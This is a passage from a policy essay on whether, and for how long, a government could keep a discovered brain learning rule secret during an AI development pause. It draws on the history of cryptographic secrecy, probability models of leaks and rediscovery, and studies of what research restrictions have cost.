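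Another objection is that review could slow the response to an emergency. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using it and related data before anyone had declared a pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions during outbreaks, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that a panel would have had to do so before it knew how serious the outbreak was. Delay matters less in neuroscience, because treating patients rarely depends on having a new theory of plasticity within weeks.

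The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, published a companion proposal for AI tools in January. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort the tools into four risk levels. They would check people who download a whole model more strictly than people who use it through an API, a service that runs the model on its owner's computers. At the highest level, someone downloading the model would have to prove, with documents such as a grant, that a specific project required it, while an API user would need only a verified identity and a good reason.

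Such checks tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions, so Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for their users, with monitoring to catch suspicious patterns over time. The emulation field is small enough for a review office to do both.

But a learning rule is harder to protect than a biological AI tool. Most of the tool's value is in its trained weights, and someone who has only the code still needs the right training data. An AI developer already has plenty of data, so the code for a better learning rule may be all they need.

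An API would also protect the rule poorly. A user could submit a network with a single connection, try different signals and watch how the weight changed. A few hundred trials might reveal the equations. To prevent this, the facility would have to refuse tiny networks, limit the number of runs and return only the trained network's behaviour, not its weights. An emulation researcher trying to understand why a model failed to learn would find these limits very frustrating. Some researchers would need to see the rule itself, so they would have to work inside the facility.

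### Deadlines and appeals

Because the laboratory wants to publish, officials take the case to a judge on day 17, two weeks after the report. The judge lets them keep the finding secret while they test it, and the panel must decide by day 93.

Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed timeline partly because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. But if a missed deadline automatically released a finding, the most difficult cases would be the most likely to be released before anyone had finished reviewing them. It would be better to make officials ask the judge for each extra month and explain the delay.

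The laboratory appeals to a tribunal of people who had no part in the decision, arguing that the reviewers tested too few tasks to justify the extrapolation. The tribunal can order another test, change the access level or release the finding. Emulation researchers should also be able to appeal if the panel refuses them access.

The panel reviews its decision every year, and immediately if another laboratory reports the same learning rule or if part of it becomes public. The draft rule's three-year limit on secrecy also applies.

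### How many sensitive papers reviewers would miss

The stroke laboratory recognised its own discovery, but others might not. Assume that neuroscientists write 20,000 relevant papers a year, that 10 are sensitive, and that a reviewer detects 80 per cent of the sensitive papers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Reviewing everything would then flag

0.8 × 10 + 0.02 × 19,990 ≈ 408 papers

Only 8 of these would be sensitive, and reviewers would miss the other 2. If a quick triage first narrowed the pool to 1,000 papers, including 9 of the 10 sensitive ones, the same reviewers would flag about 27.

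| Method | Papers flagged | Sensitive papers found | Sensitive papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for all 20,000 | 408 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Triage, then one reviewer | 27 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Triage, then two reviewers, either of whom can flag a paper | 48 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

Triage reduces false alarms from about 400 to 20 but misses roughly one more sensitive paper. Adding a second reviewer more than makes up for that extra miss if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice, both would miss some of the same papers.

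Ten sensitive papers a year is probably an overestimate if "sensitive" means able to undermine a pause. If there were only one each decade, triage with a single reviewer would delay about 200 harmless papers in that time and still have a 28 per cent chance of missing the sensitive one.

Random audits would reveal little about such rare mistakes. If officials audited 950 of the 19,000 papers that triage had excluded, they would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding the sensitive one. They could learn more by testing the system with invented papers, such as old machine-learning discoveries rewritten as findings about the cortex. If reviewers flagged only 60 out of 100 invented papers, the assumed detection rate of 80 per cent would be far too high.

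### When one person can release a finding

Several people could release the plasticity rule, including the student, a reviewer and a collaborator abroad. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous even if they all mean well. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the rule is released.

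In their model, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If publication has a true value of −1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

If any one person can decide to publish, the chance of wrongly publishing is about 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. A majority vote among five people would wrongly approve publication only about 3 per cent of the time.

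The same problem arises in reverse if any one reviewer can block a paper. Five reviewers with vetoes would stop a paper with a true value of +1 about 58 per cent of the time. This is a good reason for the panel to vote.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that the model assumes people ignore what others' silence implies. One person's choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others probably had doubts. Suppose 15 people each have a 75 per cent chance of judging a paper correctly, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Someone who favours publication should then go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody releases a harmful paper is then 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their own judgement. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2 per cent.

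Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, although the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. Letting scientists appeal a restriction, and giving it an expiry date, would offer those who disagree with it an alternative to leaking.

National laws do not solve the problem, because researchers in the most lenient country can still publish. According to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, American laboratories generate most of the pathogen data that would need the strictest controls. American rules could therefore cover much of that data, but theories of learning come from many countries. Officials could check for leniency by sending the same invented papers to each country's panel and comparing the decisions. They should also worry if laboratories start moving their plasticity research to one country,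 or if foreign co-authors keep publishing what a panel at home has withheld.

### Signs of other failures

The review itself can reveal which findings are important. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes an extreme case in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. In neuroscience, false alarms would partly hide the important findings, since about 20 of the 27 flagged papers would be harmless. A final decision to withhold a paper would reveal more, especially if the laboratory had already announced a talk about it.

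Officials could hold a few harmless papers as decoys, much as computer-security teams plant fake records to detect intruders. If AI companies began recruiting from laboratories soon after their papers were held, or hackers began attacking those laboratories, outsiders could probably tell which papers were being held. Interest in a decoy would be especially strong evidence of this, because nothing in the paper itself would explain it.

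Authors may also post a preprint before anyone has reviewed it. If one in five sensitive papers were posted this way, the chance that triage with one reviewer would catch a sensitive paper would fall from 72 to 58 per cent. Preprint servers could ask authors to answer the screening questions before posting. Officials would notice the failure when they found sensitive papers already online, and they should record how long each had been there. Demanding a paper's removal could draw attention to it when few people had read it.

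The hardest failure to detect would be scientists who stopped reporting their results. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), drawing on its author's service on university promotion committees, says that most committees would not count a managed-access release as a real contribution, though they have learned to value open-source software. The student who found the plasticity rule might have a thesis chapter that no employer could read. Other students would hear about it, and some would decide not to run a test that could lead to their own equations being restricted.

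It would be a warning sign if reports fell while the number of papers on plasticity stayed the same, if more papers included a suspiciously complete graph but no equation, or if a series of researchers left university laboratories for private companies. Article IX would let inspectors interview researchers and track their job changes, and Article X would protect people who report violations, even if they had signed confidentiality agreements. These provisions might uncover a hidden discovery, but they could also make neuroscientists more reluctant to talk to the review office.

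## How long a withheld discovery would stay secret

Withholding a discovery only postpones its release. An insider may leak it, another laboratory may make the same discovery, or outsiders may infer it from what is already public. Officials can reduce leaks by telling fewer people, but they can do very little to stop a rival laboratory from making the discovery with its own microscopes.

Cryptography offers the best evidence on how long such secrets last, because a cryptographic method, like a learning rule, can be written in a few lines of mathematics.

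### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed this openly in 1976, but James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had proved it possible in January 1970.

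Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had looked for a way to encrypt messages without a shared key because it seemed obviously impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key.

Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt. Decrypting takes the original primes, which are hard to recover from the product. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman published essentially the same method in April 1977. Another colleague of Ellis's, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. He wrote it up in August 1976, long after thinking of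 it, and Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November.

GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. By then the methods had long been public.

The open researchers also found things the secret group had missed. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that the British never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. A review office that kept a learning rule to itself might also overlook some of its uses, and so misjudge how dangerous it was.

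### Differential cryptanalysis

Another secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard in 1977. By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The unknown key cancels out of the difference between the paired messages going into each scrambling step, and patterns in the differences that come out gradually reveal the key.

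IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and published the cipher in full, but not the reasons for its design. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the team withheld the reasons after discussions with the NSA, because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Some of the ideas behind the attack appeared in open research in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990.

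The secret lasted about fifteen years even though anyone could study the cipher. Outsiders worked out several of the design criteria from the published standard. Many people also suspected the designers of hiding a deliberate weakness, though the secret was actually a strength of the cipher. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, wrote partly to end that rumour.

### Estimating a rate of rediscovery

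| Discovery | Found in secret | Found openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years |

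If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, a gap of 3.4 years suggests a chance of about 25 per cent a year, and a gap of fifteen years suggests about 6 per cent. These rates are very rough, because each is based on a single event. They may also be too high, because a method that no outsider has rediscovered may still be secret and so missing from the table. But a brain learning algorithm might be rediscovered sooner than these rates suggest, because thousands of laboratories study the cortex, whereas few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s.

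Several groups may also rediscover a withheld finding at around the same time, because they often have access to the same new tools. A laboratory that made its discovery with a new kind of microscope would probably face competition from other laboratories that buy one.

Knowing that a solution exists probably speeds up the search too. Ellis's colleagues started with a proof that a public-key system was possible and found one in less than four years. A rumour that someone had worked out how the cortex assigns credit would encourage other laboratories to keep trying, even if no details leaked.

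### The unpublished discoveries of late 2026

Governments are now trying to keep some new cryptographic discoveries secret. In a joint statement released by the NSA on 2 December 2026, three US agencies said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the affected methods and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

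The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that there had been a new and valid discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

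The agencies also had to protect users, and doing so gave outsiders clues. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA had published guidance telling operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Soghoian (2026) reported in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that within two days an independent cryptographer had used the list of methods to guess what kind of attack the government was worried about. Officials have not confirmed the guess, and it may be wrong.

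If the coalition enforcing a pause suddenly cut its limits on training compute tenfold, AI developers could guess that somebody had found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. The coalition would reveal less if it lowered the limits on a regular schedule, whether or not it had a discovery to hide.

Employees can hint at a discovery without revealing the method. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reported that vague social-media posts and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings had hinted in the preceding weeks at mathematical breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic. A neuroscientist who posted that the field was about to change would give competitors a similar hint.

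### A model of how long a secret lasts

Suppose ten outside groups are working on credit assignment, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of making the withheld discovery. The chance that none of them makes it within a year is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose also that 500 people know the secret, including the original laboratory, the reviewers and the emulation researchers with access. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is

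0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The secret therefore has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.60 × 0.61) and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three years (0.36³). These inputs are invented, so the table below shows how the answer changes with them. Its last column shows how long it takes for the chance that the secret has lasted to fall to 50 per cent.

| Outside groups | Insiders | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Even chance |
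|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | None who leak | 60% | 21% | 16 months |
| Ten at 5% | 500 | 36% | 5% | 8 months |
| Ten at 5% | 50 | 57% | 18% | 15 months |
| Ten at 1% | 500 | 55% | 16% | 14 months |
| Ten at 1% | 50 | 86% | 64% | 4.6 years |
| Ten at 5%, sped up fourfold by AI | 500 | 8% | Under 0.1% | 3 months |
| Ten at 5%, sped up fourfold by AI | 50 | 12% | 0.2% | 4 months |

Reducing only one of the risks helps much less than reducing both, and officials mainly control the number of insiders. Every extra hundred people with access reduces the chance that the secret lasts a year by about a tenth. Tiered access therefore makes the secret harder to keep, because the emulation researchers who need the learning rule count as insiders too.

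With the fourfold speed-up, each outside group does four years' work in one year, which raises its yearly chance of success from 5 to about 19 per cent. AI has already sped up mathematics a great deal, and the discoveries that the NSA is withholding came from AI companies. Neuroscience may speed up less, because experiments still have to wait for animals to learn. But an AI system could test thousands of candidate rules in simulation against recordings that laboratories have already published and can no longer keep secret.

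The model assumes that each group's chance of making the discovery is constant over time and independent of the others'. If all the groups needed the same new technique, the discovery might stay secret for years, and then another group might make it within months of the technique's arrival.

Officials may also be unsure of these inputs. Suppose they think two cases are equally likely: ten groups that each have a 5 per cent chance per year of rediscovering the algorithm, with 500 insiders, or ten groups that each have a 1 per cent chance, with 50 insiders. The chance of the secret lasting three years is then the average of 5 and 64 per cent, or about 34 per cent. If it does last that long, the probability that the second case is the true one rises to about 93 per cent. A secret that has lasted three years is therefore more likely to survive a fourth than a new secret is to survive its first.

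Officials may not know whether a withheld discovery is still secret, because a company such as Flourish could find the same learning rule and use it without telling anyone. The model estimates how long it takes somebody else to get the discovery, and that may happen years before anyone publishes it.

### A sealed emulation project

A government could put all emulation research into one closed project instead of reviewing papers from many laboratories, and release nothing until a human emulation worked. Benson-Tilsen thinks a leakproof project of this kind is implausible, and expects partial emulations to help AI developers long before a whole one exists.

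A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing anyone had ever built, so the project would need many people for many years. Some would leave and take their knowledge of its methods with them. Outsiders who learned only that a method worked could develop their own version, as Cocks did after learning that a public-key system was possible. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the project could avoid producing dangerous knowledge by copying brains without trying to understand them, because researchers would still have to build partial models to make progress.

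If 2,000 people work on the project for fifteen years, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of no leak is practically zero. Even if each person's annual chance were ten times smaller, the chance of no leak would be only 5 per cent.

Byrnes also doubts that an entire project could be kept secret, but he sees some hope of keeping a secret for a much shorter time. Researchers would first map all the connections in a human brain. The map would reveal little about how the cortex learns, so they could make it before anyone understood the cortex well enough to build AI from it. By the time somebody did, an emulation might be nearly ready. Byrnes thinks that with very good secrecy and some luck, there might then be a few years when people had emulations but no other brain-like AI.

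If each member of a team of 50 had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a discovery each year, the team would have an 86 per cent chance of going three years without a leak. If ten outside groups also each had a 5 per cent chance per year of making the same discovery, the chance of it staying secret for three years would fall to 18 per cent.

The emulation might also take longer than the secret lasts. Byrnes notes that a connectome leaves out things that may matter, such as gene activity within neurons, and that an adult brain may not work well without the body it developed with. AI developers don't have these problems because they can replace any part of the brain they don't understand with something artificial.

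Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about how much is left to protect. Benson-Tilsen wants the brain's algorithms to stay obscure. Byrnes thinks much of the relevant data has been public for years. Neuroscientists have published thousands of studies of the cortex's repeating circuits, as well as atlases showing which genes are active in each type of cell in the mouse cortex.

If Byrnes is right, there is less reason to restrict new brain maps, but a withheld learning rule is also less likely to stay secret. A good theorist at another laboratory who already has the data may need only the right idea to find the rule independently.

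Benson-Tilsen allows that a sealed emulation project could make sense if another group had already worked out the brain's algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. The project would then add little dangerous knowledge, and it might finish sooner, which would make it easier to seal.

### What a few years would be worth

If ten outside groups each had a 5 per cent chance per year of making the same discovery, and 500 insiders knew about it, the discovery would stay secret for about a year on average. With ten groups at 1 per cent and 50 insiders, the average would be between six and seven years.

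Keeping an encryption discovery secret temporarily is useful because systems can switch to newer methods in the meantime. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. If the discovery Whitehouse described stays secret until then, it will threaten far fewer important systems when it comes out.

The equivalent during a pause would be to tighten the limits on chips before the learning rule became public. To offset a tenfold cut in the computing power needed, the coalition would have to lower the draft treaty's sixteen-chip allowance to one or two chips, and inspectors would have to find thousands of small, previously legal clusters. They might manage this in a few years. A hundredfold cut would require an allowance of about a sixth of a chip, or roughly one home computer by MIRI's estimate. That limit would be impractical however long the coalition had to prepare,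 so secrecy would only postpone the problem.

Keeping a discovery secret for a few years would rarely leave enough time to finish an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. If a laboratory discovered the cortex's learning rule in 2030, it would have to keep the secret for about fifteen years. The chance of that would be about 10 per cent in the table's most favourable case, and less than one in a million with 500 insiders and ten groups at 5 per cent. A discovery made in 2042 would be much more likely to stay secret long enough, because emulation could be only a few years away.

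Byrnes would like to use any extra time to learn how the brain produces compassion and other social motives. But at the present rate, a three-year delay would let researchers characterise only about thirty more of the few thousand groups of neurons in the steering subsystem. They could make better use of the time if they already had a connectome, which is another reason to be cautious about restricting connectomes.

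A delay could also do harm if the government had the discovery and nobody outside could check how it was using it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in 2026 and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, but if it did, users lost years in which they could have switched to safer encryption without rushing. Similarly, a government that secretly used a withheld learning rule to train its own AI would break the pause that secrecy was meant to protect.

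### When to release a secret

Cryptographic agencies have usually waited a long time to disclose their discoveries. Ellis writes that they normally release such secrets only for historical accuracy, once continued secrecy clearly has no further benefit. On that principle, GCHQ waited until 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's first paper, the year Ellis died. A student who needs a thesis and a job cannot wait that long.

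The earlier draft rule would end secrecy after three years unless officials renewed it. To renew it, they should have to name the work the extra time is for, show how much of it is done and say when they expect to finish. For example, inspectors might be halfway through registering small clusters of chips, or an emulation project might be two years from completion. It should not be enough for officials to say that the algorithm is still dangerous, because they could give the same reason every three years.

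They should also release the original finding if another laboratory publishes an equally complete version. Continued secrecy would then mostly harm the first laboratory, which would get no credit and could not correct mistakes in the published version. Releasing the original recordings would also help emulation researchers.

Partial rediscoveries are harder to handle. Suppose an outside theorist publishes five possible learning rules, and one of them is right. If officials respond by releasing the secret, they will tell everyone which rule to use, and if they deny only the wrong guesses, they will reveal almost as much. Officials should therefore refuse to comment on any guess and announce releases on fixed dates each year, so that the timing does not confirm a particular paper.

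The coalition could give inspectors a few months to lower the compute limits before a planned release. Inspectors would not have that time after a leak, so the coalition should prepare the lower limits as soon as it withholds a finding.

People from outside the agency that asked for the secrecy should help decide whether to release a discovery. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. For a learning rule, they would have to include emulation researchers, because much of the harm from waiting would fall on them.

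## What secrecy would cost emulation research

How badly secrecy would damage emulation research depends on what is kept secret. Researchers could hardly map brains without sharing data. But nobody knows how the cortex assigns credit, and they have made progress without that knowledge. They will need it only when they try to build an emulation that learns.

### What emulation takes from open projects

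An open project called FlyWire produced the connectome of the adult fruit fly. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and a community of proofreaders corrected its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the result and has more than forty authors.

FlyWire shared its map while it was still being corrected. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analysed a version with 127,978 neurons, when proofreaders had completed only about 80 per cent of the optic lobes, which process vision. A later version has 139,255. Most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were light-sensing cells, so researchers could study the rest of the brain without them. Anyone can browse and download the map, and *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* directs readers to corrected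 cells and labels that are not yet in an official release.

Sharing also spreads the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 to reconstruct. Faster microscopes and AI tracing have cut this to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. The real figure would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons' large size and complicated shapes make them slow to proofread.

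Researchers depend even more on sharing when they need data on both neural activity and wiring. A model needs both because a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets with both from the same animal exceptionally rare. The largest for the cortex comes from the MICrONS project, which recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue under an electron microscope. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and the project released it openly with search tools.

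Researchers have used the data from this one mouse for very different purposes. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* used it to relate what neurons do to their shape and position, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used it to work out which neurons connect. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* used the same images to study how the brain controls blood flow into its smallest vessels, a question that nobody would have spent years slicing a mouse's cortex just to answer. It also checked some of its findings against public images of human tissue.

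Even with all this sharing, emulation researchers are short of data. Most connectomes lack information about the molecules that help determine how strongly a synapse acts. Recordings of ordinary activity often fit many models equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate particular neurons and see what changes. A secrecy rule that made laboratories nervous about releasing recordings would worsen a shortage that already holds the field back.

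Zanichelli and colleagues think that university laboratories need help from startups and from focused research organisations, which each take on one large technical project, and that both need reliable long-term funding. Such organisations could keep a learning rule secret more easily than a university could, because their staff do not need to publish a thesis. But restricting publication might drive away funders who insist on openness, such as Astera.

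### The stage a control would target

Officials could divide laser fusion by type of design, but emulation research divides more naturally by stage. The table compares the narrow control proposed earlier, on findings about credit assignment, with a broad one on all research into how the mammalian cortex is wired and how it works.

| Stage | What researchers share | Under the narrow control | Under the broad control |
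|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and tracing | Images, software, proofreading | Open | Restricted for the cortex |
| Cell atlases | Cell types and gene activity | Open | Restricted for the cortex |
| Recording activity | Recordings and the stimuli that produced them | Open, unless they reveal how synapses get credit | Restricted for the cortex |
| Models with fixed connections | Code, settings, test scores | Open | Restricted for the cortex |
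| Models that learn | Learning rules, long recordings, code | Laboratories submit results on credit assignment | Restricted for the cortex |

The narrow control would not have restricted FlyWire or the MICrONS release. Both show which neurons connect, and MICrONS also shows how they respond, but neither shows how the connections change. Most of the field's work over the next few years would also be unrestricted. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, collecting every kind of data from the same individuals, and finding out which biological details an emulation needs. Worms and flies have no cortex, striatum, cerebellum or hippocampus, so their learning rules would fall outside the definition. Zebrafish do have a cerebellum, so some work on them might need review.

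Exempting research on flies helps emulation researchers but leaves a gap in the restrictions. Flies learn from reward and punishment, and a rule that explained how their brains determine which synapses to change might also be useful to an AI developer. Officials could close the gap by covering every species, but the restrictions would then apply to the experiments that the field needs to do first.

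### Building an emulation that learns

Suppose a government is withholding the learning rule from researchers who have a complete map of a mouse's cortex and a model that reproduces its activity for a few seconds. The researchers might still make the model learn by copying the chemistry of each synapse in enough detail, but they would need to know which molecules matter, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as one of the field's central unsolved questions. They would also need molecular data that most connectomes lack.

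If researchers built a working emulation, it is unclear whether the control would apply to it. A programmer could run the emulation, but it would not explain how a synapse gets information about its effect on later results, and such an explanation is one of the conditions in the narrow definition. Somebody could then experiment on the emulation until they understood it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict the emulation itself, which would harm the field much more than withholding one paper.

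An easier way would be to give the model an engineered learning rule, such as backpropagation. The model might learn well, but not as the mouse did. After a month its habits could differ from the mouse's, and nobody could tell which came from the brain and which from the substitute rule. In a human emulation, the same problem would remove much of the reason to trust it, which is that it is a copy of a person.

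The remaining option is tiered access, which would let approved researchers build a faithful model, though more slowly and with fewer colleagues to consult. Without such access, secrecy might make it impossible to build an emulation that learns.

### Checking that an emulation is faithful

Researchers can test a brain model by checking how well it predicts activity they didn't use to fit it. They can also give it a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Both tests work without a learning rule as long as they are short.

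Learning takes longer to check. In the earlier example of a single connection, one step of a Hebbian rule and one step of an error-driven rule gave weights that differed by only 0.08. An experimenter who can measure the weight only to within 0.1 cannot tell after one step which rule the synapse uses. After ten steps the difference is about 1, which is easy to detect. An emulation with the wrong learning rule could likewise pass every test on its first day and be quite unlike the original brain by the end of the year.

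Outsiders could run longer tests without knowing the learning rule. They could teach the same maze to the emulation and to similar mice, and compare how fast each improves and what mistakes each makes. These tests would catch many bad emulations, but someone who can see only a model's outputs cannot be certain that it is an emulation rather than a mere simulation.

If the research were secret, a developer who claimed to have a faithful human emulation would be asking the public to trust the few people allowed to inspect it. The developer and the government might both want the emulation to be judged faithful, because the pause could then end. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations even now, when most of its models are open.

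The field also has few people qualified to check its work. The same team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. If only 50 of the 500 were cleared to see the research, most of the experts would be unable to check it. Clearing all 500 would restore proper scrutiny, but under the earlier model's main assumptions, the secret would then have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting a year.

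A government could reduce this problem by including people who doubt the project among the critics it clears, and by letting them publish their verdicts but not the learning rule. It could also set the tests before anyone has an emulation to defend.

### How much research restrictions have cost elsewhere

Nobody has measured how secrecy would affect neuroscience, but economists and biosecurity researchers have measured the effects of restrictions in other fields and found losses ranging from modest to severe.

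The best-designed comparison involves the human genome. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did. From 2001 it controlled the use of its data by contract, until the public project caught up in 2002 or 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked 1,682 of these genes. By 2009 they had led to an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests existed for 3 per cent of them, compared with 5.4 per cent of the other genes.

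Part of this difference arose because the public project had deliberately targeted medically important genes first. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. Whether a gene became free in 2002 or 2003 seems to have had little to do with its value, but scientists knew less about the later group for years afterwards, as if research on those genes had permanently fallen a year behind. Across several methods, Williams found that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

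This loss is surprisingly large, given that anyone could view the data and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. A withheld learning rule would be far less accessible, so the loss of follow-up work could be much greater. But scientists who avoided Celera's genes could study others, so some of the research moved elsewhere and the total fell by less than 20 to 30 per cent. Legal restrictions also don't always reduce follow-up work. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patents on human genes made no important difference to later work.

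A study of laboratory mice measured what happened when restrictions ended. DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering mice and imposed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. Its agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 removed most of these conditions. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a researcher who had needed a costly licence and had to report to DuPont every year could now fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

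In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) compared papers describing 130 of these mice with about 2,000 papers on mice that the agreements did not cover. The agreements raised annual citations of the DuPont mouse papers by about 30 per cent relative to the trend for the other mice. Citations from senior scientists who had not used a particular mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while those from previous users rose by only 13 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The new citing papers also covered more varied subjects. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) add that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which it might have done if inventors had needed the old restrictions as an incentive.

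For neuroscience, this is mainly evidence about tiered access, because the papers describing the mice were always public and only the conditions for using the animals changed. The result suggests that an approval system mostly keeps out newcomers with speculative ideas, who have the least reason to put up with paperwork. Emulation needs such people because nobody knows which biological details matter.

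### Wartime secrecy

The closest measurement of the effects of compulsory secrecy comes from the Second World War. The US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the harm done by longer secrecy.

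Among firms without research contracts from the main wartime science agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the trend in similar patents. Most of the lost inventions would have followed within a few years. Later inventors cited both groups at similar rates, so secrecy seems to have interrupted progress without causing the work to be forgotten.

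Gross found no such loss for the agency's own contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other trusted people. This finding is encouraging for tiered access, but the contractors also had the government as a guaranteed customer, which may have kept their work going.

The orders affected the firms themselves for longer. Those that had many patent applications ordered secret were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Large firms could do this more easily because they were better able to rely on trade secrets, so the greater effect on small firms suggests that some gave up the research. A small emulation laboratory might also change subject if its first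 important result were withheld.

Secrecy appears to have worked. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. But these patents covered inventions made in a wartime economy, and most of the inventions were ready to use. A learning rule is more like basic science, and far more later work may depend on it.

### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

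After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on who could handle certain pathogens and how laboratories had to guard them. Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) gives their results, including those for a bacterium that the rules did not cover. The last column of the table divides the increase in cost per paper by the increase for that bacterium.

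| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Relative to the unregulated bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
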